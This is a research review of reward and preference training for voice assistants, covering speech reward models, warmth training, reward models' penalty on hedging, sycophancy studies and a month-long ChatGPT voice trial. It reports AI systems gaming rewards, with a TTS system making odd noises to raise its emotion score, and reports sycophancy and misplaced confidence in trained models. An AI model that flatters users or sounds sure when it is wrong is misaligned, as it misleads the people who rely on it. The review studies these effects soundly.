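If people prefer lively, fluent voices, training on their judgements should make an assistant's voice livelier and more fluent. Researchers can check this by comparing the same model before and after the training. Several teams have published such comparisons since 2025, but their aim was to improve the speech, not to study whether it misleads anyone.

### How Meta built a reward model for speech

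The most detailed account comes from Meta. Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, describe a Generative Speech Reward Model, which writes an assessment of a recording before scoring it. The company's TTS software generated about 6,600 conversations between a user and an assistant, each lasting around 50 seconds. On average, about seven people rated each recording on this sheet:

| Item | What raters judged |
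|---|---|
| Expressive intensity | How emotionally vivid the speech sounds |
| Expressive correctness | Whether the emotion suits the words and the context |
| Intonation | Pitch movement and stress |
| Breaths and fillers | Whether breaths, pauses and hesitations sound natural |
| Mispronunciation | Whether the speaker mispronounces anything |
| Pacing | Speed and timing |
| Human-likeness | How closely the speech resembles a person in conversation |

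Every item except mispronunciation had a five-point scale on which higher was better. A vivid delivery therefore scores higher for intensity than a calm one, but it can lose marks for correctness if the emotion doesn't fit.

To turn these ratings into training material, software located every vowel and measured its pitch, loudness and length, and how much the pitch and loudness changed. It sorted the measurements into bands from "very low" to "very high". GPT-4o used these and the transcript to note the strengths and problems of each sentence. It then received the human ratings and wrote an assessment to justify them. Its instructions required the scores to match the human ones exactly, while the reasoning had to "appear fully self-derived". The stated reasons are therefore GPT-4o's justifications after the fact, and the raters may have had quite different ones. Meta trained a smaller model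 on 4,579 of these examples to produce an assessment and scores directly from audio.

One recording includes the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Its assessment lists the varied pitch on "France" as a strength and the weak "is" as a flaw. Like other naturalness ratings, it does not measure whether the sentence is true.

The assessments also often list a falling pitch as a strength. Goupil and colleagues found that a falling pitch makes a voice sound certain and honest, so this reward might favour a certain-sounding delivery even though nobody rated certainty. But the evidence is thin, because the same praise appears in the assessment of a recording that people rated only 2 out of 5 for human-likeness.

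On speech from a different Meta system, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings of human-likeness. By a standard correction for noise in the ratings, a perfect predictor of the raters' shared opinion would reach about 0.83. Shen and colleagues describe the model's result as close to human consistency, because the average ratings of two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.53. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, since averages over half the raters are noisier than averages over all of them. The model still did better than the alternatives they tested, none of which got above 0.28 on the same recordings.

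### What changed when Meta trained on the reward

Meta then used the reward model to train a speech-native assistant that can listen and speak at the same time. Voice actors recorded 9,200 prompts, and the assistant gave four spoken replies to each. Each reply's reward was the unweighted average of eight scores, seven for the items on the rating sheet and one for how simple and casual the wording was. The wording score favoured contractions, idioms and short sentences over academic vocabulary. The reward model had learned to give this score from labels produced by another AI model.

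The researchers also developed scores for contextual awareness and spontaneity but left them out of the reward. The contextual awareness score would have favoured a friendly tone by default and penalised off-topic replies. The spontaneity score would have favoured self-corrections and phrases such as "you know?". So the reward didn't directly encourage friendly wording, but it also lacked the only score that covered whether a reply addressed the question.

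Averaging the scores equally gives breaths and fillers as much weight as intonation, although raters' scores for breaths and fillers were only weakly related to their scores for human-likeness. Training on this average doesn't necessarily teach the assistant to add hesitations, because raters score how natural the breaths and fillers sound, and a recording with none can still get full marks.

Shen and colleagues set β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model, at 0.01. If a reply gains one point on one of the eight scores, its average rises by 0.125, which at the theoretical optimum would multiply its odds by exp(12.5), or roughly 270,000. Real training stops far short of this, and the method they used often rescales rewards, which changes the effective β. But a penalty this small does little to limit how far a favoured style can spread, so the limit has to come from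 stopping early or from the reward itself.

To test the result, the researchers played people pairs of replies to 50 new prompts, with one reply from the assistant before training and one from after. Five people judged each pair.

| Quality | Trained version better | Original better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| Tone | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Intonation | 66% | 16% | 18% |
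| Pacing | 60% | 10% | 30% |

With only 50 prompts, the 82% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. The improvement is in human listeners' judgments, so the assistant had not merely found sounds that the reward model scored too highly.

This is good evidence that training on ratings can make an assistant sound more human, but weaker evidence about what people want, because the raters chose the reply that seemed more "natural / human-like". When Girard and colleagues asked separate groups which voice sounded human and which they would rather talk to, the answers often differed. Shen and colleagues don't report how the assistant's pitch, pace or breathing changed. It may have become livelier, or it may have stopped making robotic-sounding mistakes, which wouldn't necessarily make it more persuasive.

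The main results and appendices include no test of whether the assistant was accurate, whether it sounded surer when it was right, or whether people relied on it more. The training prompts included a category called "intelligence", but the categories listed for the listening test are chitchat, vocal style, following instructions about style, and emotional well-being.

### Why developers turned to human judgement

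Before they used listeners' opinions, many developers rewarded text-to-speech systems for producing speech that transcription software could understand. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, show why this can be a problem. They started with a Korean voice trained to imitate 18 hours of recordings of a woman speaking to customers. They then trained one version with a reward for clear transcription and another with three rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), each using 200 new pairs of recordings in which people had chosen the better one. To compare these and other systems, 27 people chose the voice with the more natural pitch and flow.

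| Version | Characters transcribed wrongly | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.9% | 1150 |
| Trained for clear transcription | 2.2% | 754 |
| Human choices, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| Human choices, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| Human choices, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

The ratings work like chess ratings, so the gap between the first two versions means listeners would choose the imitation-only voice about 91% of the time. Training for clear transcription had made the other voice monotonous by narrowing its pitch range. Training can therefore change prosody a great deal even when the reward doesn't measure it.

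The effect of training on human choices is less clear. Shin and colleagues emphasise that the second round scored highest, but its lead over the imitation-only voice implies a win rate of only 56%. The 596 votes were spread over nine systems, with about 130 votes involving each, so this lead could easily be chance. The first and third rounds scored below the imitation-only voice. The pitch measurements Shin and colleagues plot compare the voice before and after transcription training, so they don't show whether training on human choices made it livelier than it was at the start.

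Some developers have since dropped automatic rewards. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (Fish Audio Team, 2026), published in October, describes a TTS system for dramatic performance whose only reward is a model of human preference. The company's previous system also had rewards for clear transcription and for matching a reference voice, but these penalised laughs, long pauses and whispers. Dropping them removed a restraint on some humanlike cues. The team also dropped the penalty for drifting, which amounts to setting β to zero. Instead, they take only a few training steps and cap the reward, so that an extreme performance is rewarded no more than a very good one.

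Other developers still use no human ratings at this stage. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), published the same month, rewards only correct words and similarity to the reference voice. The argument about approval training doesn't apply to this kind of training, no matter how human the voice sounds.

A flawed reward model can also accidentally limit how much training amplifies humanlike cues. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, found that an emotional TTS system could raise its emotion score by producing odd noises, which made it sound worse. With a more robust reward model, listeners found the speech more natural and more emotionally expressive. Better reward models may therefore make humanlike cues more effective, because the system has to produce those cues to get a high score.

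### Rewards for casual speech and a fitting tone

Lu and colleagues' reward model, SDiaReward, favours casual speech more than Meta's does, because its labels always rank a version with fillers above one in written style. For the 2,250 training pairs of this kind, a language model wrote both versions and the same TTS software read them. Lu and colleagues had people judge 20 randomly chosen pairs from the full dataset, which also includes human recordings paired with synthetic copies, and the judgements matched the labels 77% of the time. A developer who trained on those labels would be rewarding a preference that listeners often don't share.

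SDiaReward also tends to score studio recordings of people reading a script lower than spontaneous conversations from YouTube. An assistant trained on it might learn to sound conversational even when reading out a dosage. But Lu and colleagues tested only whether the model picks the intended recording, and left training an assistant with it to future work. SDiaReward is therefore evidence of what developers might reward, but not of how those rewards would affect an assistant.

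*ParaS2S* does include such training. Its reward depends on whether a reply's words and tone suit the user's apparent emotion, age, gender or sarcasm. In one example, a user mentions that the city plans to build a mall nearby. A suitable reply is cheerful and calls the news wonderful if she sounds happy, but is sympathetic and asks what worries her if she sounds angry. On a five-point scale, an automatic judge gave the original model 2.35, a version trained to imitate suitable replies 3.96, and the version trained on the reward 4.38.

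Adapting to the user can be helpful, as when the assistant tells a child that buying shares may require a parent. But it can also come close to sycophancy. In another example, a user sarcastically praises the assistant's answers, and in the model reply the assistant apologizes and asks what was wrong with them. If the answers were right, the apology would give the user a reason to doubt them. The reward contains no check on this, although the researchers tested the trained model on general voice-assistant tasks, including knowledge questions, and found that it had largely kept its original abilities.

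In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge compares replies on turn-taking and on short listener responses such as "mm-hm", with instructions to assess timing and "not answer quality". This is a sensible way to isolate timing, but an assistant can score well for seeming attentive whether or not it then answers correctly.

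### How several rewards combine

Developers can combine a reward for sounding human with other rewards that might limit its effect. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) built four sets of preference pairs, about 166,000 pairs in all, and trained a spoken dialogue model on them with DPO. An AI judge scored the meaning of each reply by how coherent and relevant it was. Automatic tools scored audio quality, intelligibility and how closely the emotion matched a human recording of the same turn. For these last three, both replies in a pair had the same words, so the preference concerned only the sound.

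| Measure | Before training | Trained on this measure alone | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Audio quality, out of 5 | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Words transcribed wrongly | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Emotional match, average rank among five systems (1 is best) | 2.29 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

Each set improved its own measure when used alone. Combining them improved the first three measures but unintentionally left the emotional match, a humanlike cue, worse than before training. Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for meaning encouraged safe, generic replies with less emotion. The emotion pairs were also only 13% of the total, so the other sets may have outweighed them.

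These preferences did not come from people, so the experiment shows how rewards interact rather than the effect of human approval. The gain in audio quality may not mean much to listeners, because it was measured with an automatic score called UTMOS. When Shen and colleagues tested a later version of UTMOS on their two sets of recordings, its average scores correlated at −0.19 and 0.20 with people's ratings of human-likeness.

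How developers scale rewards also matters. *SteerDuplex* (2026), a September report on conversational speech models, subtracts each reward's average within a group of replies and divides by the standard deviation before adding the rewards together. This prevents a reward with large numbers from dominating the total, but it can magnify trivial differences. Suppose an assistant gives four replies to the question about the last train, and a developer weights accuracy and naturalness equally. The last two columns show how far each reply's total is above or below the group's average.

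| Reply | Accuracy | Naturalness | Total from raw scores | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.0 | +0.35 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 4.1 | +0.45 | +0.55 |
| C | 0 | 4.2 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| D | 0 | 4.3 | −0.35 | +0.34 |

Training makes replies with a positive total more likely. With the raw scores, it encourages both right answers. After rescaling, it discourages A, which is right, and encourages D, which is wrong but scores 0.3 points higher for naturalness. Giving accuracy one and a half times the weight of naturalness would correct this. But no weight helps when all four replies are right or all four are wrong, because their accuracy scores are then equal and cancel out. Training then favors replies only for sounding natural, even if every reply gives the wrong time.

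Developers can also reward a particular cue directly. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate reward for laughter, which the developers had to trade off against clear transcription and similarity to the original voice. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for emphasis to counter the monotony that Shin and colleagues found. In both cases, the developer decides how much to encourage the cue, and listeners' approval may have little influence on that decision.

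*WavAlign*, described earlier, applies preference training only to the words. *Towards More Expressive Spoken LLMs* (2026) instead rewards words and sound separately, which should stop a pleasant voice from earning credit for poor wording. It wouldn't make the voice sound less assured when the words are wrong, because the reward for sound wouldn't depend on their accuracy.

### Imitation as a rival explanation

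A voice can also pick up social cues from the recordings it learned to imitate, without any training on human approval. People tend to slow down when they want to be polite, a habit that developers are unlikely to have deliberately programmed into AI voices. To test whether the voices had picked it up, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, had 11 Google voices and 11 OpenAI voices read the same 105-word introduction, ten times with an instruction to be polite and formal and ten times with one to be casual and informal.

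All 22 voices were slower on average when prompted to be polite. The difference was statistically significant for every Google voice and for eight of the OpenAI voices. On average, the polite reading took 26% longer with Google's voices (45.7 seconds compared with 36.3) and 8% longer with OpenAI's (35.5 compared with 32.9).

Rabin and colleagues infer that the systems learned the pattern from human speech. This is plausible, but they tested finished products and did not observe the training. Google and OpenAI may also have used rewards to train their voice models to follow style instructions convincingly, which could have strengthened the pattern. Differences in recordings, rewards or model design could explain the gap between the companies.

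The effects were often larger than in a parallel study of people, and the researchers suggest that AI voices may exaggerate the human habit. We would expect this if approval training had amplified the habit. But the researchers calculated effect size by dividing the difference in duration by how much the recordings vary, and ten readings by one synthetic voice probably vary less than readings by different people. The synthetic effect could therefore look larger even if the voices slowed down no more than people do.

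The Korean experiment is more direct evidence for imitation, because the voice trained only to copy a real speaker did about as well with listeners as the best version trained on their choices. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) combines imitation with rewards by training a reward model to score recordings of human experts above synthetic speech. This is much like training on human preferences, except that the expert recording is always treated as the preferred one, so no listener has to choose.

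Imitation doesn't explain Meta's result as easily, because the original assistant had already learned from a large collection of speech and the comparison measured what further training added. The result supports the amplification claim for human-sounding speech in general, but doesn't establish it for warmth or confidence, which the researchers did not measure separately. The comparison also didn't test the reliance claim. The trained assistant might mislead people more often because it sounds like someone who knows the answer. It might also help them if better pacing and intonation make a correct answer easier to follow.

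## Confidence, warmth and agreement in text models

Researchers have studied confidence, warmth and agreement more closely in text models than in voice assistants, and have sometimes tested how readers respond to these traits. Their findings are only indirect evidence about voice assistants, because a listener also hears tone and usually can't look back at what the assistant said.

### How reward models treat hedging

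Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* that a publicly available reward model penalised expressions of doubt. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer, and averaged its scores for three kinds of opening.

| Opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's" | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | "I'm 100% certain it's" | 0.82 |
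| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | −1.86 |

If a single pair of replies had these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people choose the plain one over the hedged one 99.7% of the time.

Human raters penalized hedging much less than the reward model did. Zhou and colleagues searched the reward model's preference data and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, which corresponds to a reward gap of at most about 0.2, rather than 5.9. Emphasis was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters showed no matching preference for it.

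The reward model may therefore have turned a mild dislike into a severe penalty. However, it scored openings that didn't name a city, and it might penalize a hedge less in a complete answer. The raters may also have had a good reason for their dislike. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones, so someone who rejects hedged answers will also reject many wrong ones.

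Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein and colleagues took right and wrong answers to test questions, added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some, and scored the answers with five reward models, including the one from the 2024 study. Ideally, a reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a direct wrong answer. All five instead tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also made the models an average of 22.6% less accurate at picking it over a wrong one.

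This supports the assumption, in the earlier example of the assured tone, that the reward model gives assurance the same bonus on right and wrong answers. Real reward models come close to doing that, at least for written assurance.

### Two ways to correct the penalty

Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the penalty without retraining the reward model. A reward model converts each reply into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for hedged answers and for direct answers with the same content, then subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of one, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every new reply:

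corrected h = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the reply lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1, the score no longer depends on the hedging direction.

The correction reduced the penalty in all five models. When a reward model could rank the unhedged answers correctly, it still scored direct answers higher after the correction, and when it couldn't, it scored hedged ones higher. This is roughly what a developer would want. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

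The method worked less consistently when the answers ended with a stated confidence of low, medium or high. In one model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it also removed useful information. A developer would therefore have to adjust α for each model. Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the corrected scores, so we don't know whether an assistant trained this way would learn to hedge at the right times.

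Leng and colleagues had earlier found that reward models prefer high stated confidence even when the answer is otherwise identical. Besides retraining the reward model, they tried adjusting its scores while training the assistant:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(c − 0.5)

In this formula, r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0.

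| Stated confidence | Answer with r = 1.6 | Answer with r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.08 | −0.08 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 0.76 |

One change to training rewards a model for expressing confidence only when its answer is better than average. In tests on two text models, this change made the models' stated confidence match their accuracy more closely, without making their answers noticeably less accurate.

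Developers could adapt the formula to speech by using c to measure how confident the voice sounds. They would need to calculate r from the words alone, since a pleasant voice might otherwise raise r and make a wrong answer look better than average. An assistant can say "I'm not entirely sure" briskly and with a falling pitch, so correcting the wording alone would not be enough. Listeners in the cloned-voice experiment also rated confident-sounding clips as more natural and pleasant, so ratings of sound could penalise a doubtful tone even after developers stopped penalising doubtful words.

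### Do readers follow confident wording?

Hedges carry some information about whether an answer is right, but not much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss about three-quarters of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the wording scored 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

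Zhou and colleagues tested how people use such wording in a trivia game about little-known capital cities. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was emphatic or plain, so they treated plain answers as certain too. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

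Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned the result of each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer themselves. When the AI was emphatic about every right answer and hedged every wrong one, players made the right decision 97% of the time. For another group, the AI gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. These players relied on emphatic wrong answers 73% of the time and made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds.

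This is over-reliance, but it was a reasonable strategy. About 66% of the emphatic answers in those rounds were right, so relying on one gained an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points. The players had no better way to tell which emphatic answers were wrong, so always relying on them would have been the best policy. The over-reliance here was due more to how the answers were worded than to poor judgment by the players.

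The effect also persisted after the AI's wording matched its accuracy again. In the remaining 30 rounds, these players made the right decision only 86% of the time. They rarely relied on hedged answers, so many of their later mistakes probably came from looking up emphatic answers that were right. People who notice misplaced confidence can therefore come to rely on an AI too little. Players who had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered almost completely, making the right decision 98% of the time.

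The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably makes the rest look more skilful than typical users. Voice assistant users don't get a score after each answer, so they may take much longer to notice that the assistant's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A brief spoken hedge is also easier to miss than a written one.

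### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

The most prominent study of trained warmth is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature* in April. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT‑4o to make each reply sound warmer without changing its meaning or factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT‑4o itself, to produce replies like the rewritten ones.

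The models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The paper's summary says error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but most of the averages in its main results are lower, so the larger figures probably describe particular combinations of models and questions.

| What the user's message contained | Average increase in errors after warmth training |
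|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Happiness and anger did not significantly change the effect of warmth training. Sadness did, possibly because the model learned from human writing, in which people often soften or avoid unwelcome facts when someone is upset.

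Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also performed about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

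The cold models are a useful but imperfect comparison. Training GPT‑4o to be cold was unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate than for the warm version, and the cold model may have changed less as a result. A cold style could also improve accuracy by making the model's answers more direct.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion using a different comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of each model learned from the original ChatGPT replies and another from warm rewrites. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models.

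| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On these tests, training on the original replies lowered performance as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

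The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The second study included none of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold. It used mostly small models, which may be easier to damage. Its original replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, so learning to imitate them might have made a newer model worse whatever their tone. In the first study, GPT‑4o had at least rewritten the cold replies. Training separate copies of one model on original, warm and cold replies under the same conditions would help settle the question.

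Warmth did lower some scores in another experiment by Shi and colleagues, who trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. With warm replies throughout, accuracy on common misconceptions stayed within two points of the original, but scores on a test of honesty under pressure fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the researchers kept warmth for emotional support and used a direct, firm or professional tone elsewhere, the honesty scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. Using warmth only where it is useful may therefore avoid much of the decline.

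### From warm words to a warm voice

The *Nature* study used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. The researchers had decided in advance that the examples would be warm, so the study doesn't show that training on human approval makes models warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they didn't test this. The *HUMT DUMT* results suggest that readers instead slightly prefer less warm wording. The *Nature* study also counted the models' mistakes but didn't measure how many of them users believed.

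The study is still relevant to the argument about approval training because the earlier worked example assumed that warm and plain replies were wrong equally often. Suppose instead that only the warm reply is wrong in 12% of pairs and only the plain reply is wrong in 5%, a gap close to the study's average. In the remaining 83%, listeners choose the warm reply 70% of the time, as before. Even if they caught every error, they would choose the warm reply in 0.83 × 70% + 5% = 63% of all pairs. Approval training would still favour warmth, and it would now also make the assistant less accurate.

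Whether this could happen in a voice assistant depends on its design. Training only the TTS software to sound warmer wouldn't make the answers less accurate, but training a speech-native model for a warm tone could also make its words more validating. The results on sadness might also matter more in speech, because a speech-native model can detect sadness from a user's voice, whereas users in the text experiments had to write that they were sad. *ParaS2S* already rewards replies that suit the user's apparent emotion. A developer using such rewards could check that the model answers a factual question just as accurately when the user sounds upset.

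### Why people approve of agreement

The evidence that people approve of a harmful quality is clearer for agreement than for warmth. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants on personal conflicts. A 2026 version in *Science* added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

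In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit, where users had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either supported that person or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares people who received a supportive reply with those who received a critical one. The figures for trust and future use come from the first Reddit experiment and the live conversations.

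| Outcome | Difference with a supportive reply |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% to 62% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% to 28% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% to 15% higher |
| Trust in the AI's ability | 6% to 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | 6% to 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Writing a message is closer to a real decision than giving a rating, though in the Reddit experiments the other person was imaginary.

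The experiments compared two extremes, so they probably exaggerate how much people like flattery. For the live conversations, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They included no balanced reply for comparison. Some participants had presumably behaved well and so had good reason to rate the second chatbot lower. The Reddit experiments avoid part of this problem, since the supportive reply went against a fairly clear consensus.

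In one of the Reddit experiments, the researchers also made some replies warm and casual, like a message from a close friend, and others neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right, whether they wanted to make amends, or how they rated the reply's quality. The only exception was that replies that supported the user raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the style was warm. What the AI said therefore seems to have mattered much more than how friendly it sounded. A warm voice may have more influence than a greeting like "Hey there", but this result is a reason not to assume so.

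Trust ratings can fail to show how much a reply influences people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the reply lower, but the reply affected their views of the dispute just as much. A label or spoken reminder that an assistant is an AI could likewise lower trust ratings without making people less likely to follow a wrong answer.

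Training on user ratings can increase sycophancy if users give higher ratings to replies that support them, as may have happened with the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Fein and colleagues found sycophancy in all five reward models they tested. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model had got right without one, the models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

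The method that reduced the penalty on hedging didn't solve this. Removing the direction associated with agreement made the reward models less likely to agree with suggestions, whether wrong or right. Agreeing is often the correct response, so a reward model can't ignore it. A developer needs to know whether the user is right, which is harder to tell from a spoken conversation about a family argument than from a test question.

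### Warm wording and readers' decisions

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether warm wording makes people rely on a chatbot. In one, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain considered an imaginary city's plan for a flood barrier. They read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks, decided whether to approve the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again.

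The assistant used the same arguments with every participant. For half of them, it added greetings, praise and emojis. For another half, chosen independently of the first, it explained the arguments using examples from their job, studies or hobbies.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Participants' confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less when the assistant had only warmth or only personal context added. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. Praise and personal references may have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to win them over.

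The evidence for these effects is not very strong. They were smaller than the study could reliably detect, and warmth and context no longer had significant effects on their own after the researchers adjusted for reply length and readability. But that adjustment is hard to interpret because adding warmth or context changed both length and readability.

Neither cue had a detectable effect on trust or decisions. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Only about 290 people had first approved it, so the margin of error for comparing warm and neutral wording is roughly 11 percentage points. This rules out a very large effect but not a modest one. The task also had no right answer, so participants who changed their minds weren't necessarily making a mistake.

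The other experiment did include wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a warm or neutral chatbot, and three of the six answers were wrong. They could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

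Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. This is direct evidence for the reliance claim for text models, and a test of voices would need a similar design. However, participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, whether or not they got it right, so they had little financial reason to check. A warm chatbot might have less influence on someone deciding how much medicine to take.

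The two results may differ because the tasks differed. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth mainly affects people who are unsure of an answer, and that uncertainty mattered little in the flood-barrier task because a bad decision had no consequences. The warm assistant in that task was also arguing against experts, so its friendliness may have looked like a sales technique.

In the quiz, whether people checked an answer depended mostly on their existing habits and their trust in chatbots. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Voice assistants may make checking less common, since people often use them while cooking or driving and can't easily open another page. If so, a warm voice could leave more users with a wrong answer than warm text would, even if it were no more persuasive.

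## Evidence from voice assistants in everyday use

Most of the experiments on voices lasted a single session. People who use an assistant for weeks can get used to its voice, catch some of its mistakes and learn what is worth asking it, and any of these could change how much the voice influences them. Researchers have now followed users for longer, and OpenAI has published some findings from its own platform. Nearly all of this work measures how people feel about an assistant rather than whether they follow its wrong answers.

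### The four-week ChatGPT trial

The most direct evidence comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got a non-personal one, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

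The engaging voice came from written instructions, not extra training. Both voice groups used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a speech-native model, with one of the same two voices, and only the instructions differed. For one group, the researchers told the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. For the other, they told it to be "formal, composed, and efficient", keep a neutral tone whatever the user's mood and concentrate on accurate information. Of the rival explanations described earlier, this is product design rather than approval training, so the trial can't test the amplification claim.

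The instructions changed both the wording and the delivery, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Emotion-detection software rated the engaging version as more positive in wording and happier in tone. The text group had ChatGPT's default personality, so comparing text with either voice also mixes the effect of hearing replies with that of a different personality.

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and kept 981. They excluded people for reasons such as missing too many daily tasks or surveys, and a few for typing instead of talking. If people who disliked one of the voices were more likely to drop out, the results would make that voice look better than it was. About 70% of those who remained had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so some of their reactions may have been to its novelty.

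### Effects by mode and by time spent

The clearest effect of the engaging voice was that people talked for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The researchers had to estimate typing time, so the comparison between the two voices is more reliable. A developer who treated time spent as an approval signal would have favoured the engaging voice, which kept people talking about 11% longer than the neutral one.

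Participants also filled in weekly questionnaires on loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that gets in the way of other things). The table shows the difference in points between each voice group's final scores and the text group's, adjusted for earlier scores, age, gender, conversation type and daily time.

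| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Contact with people (0 to 5) | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
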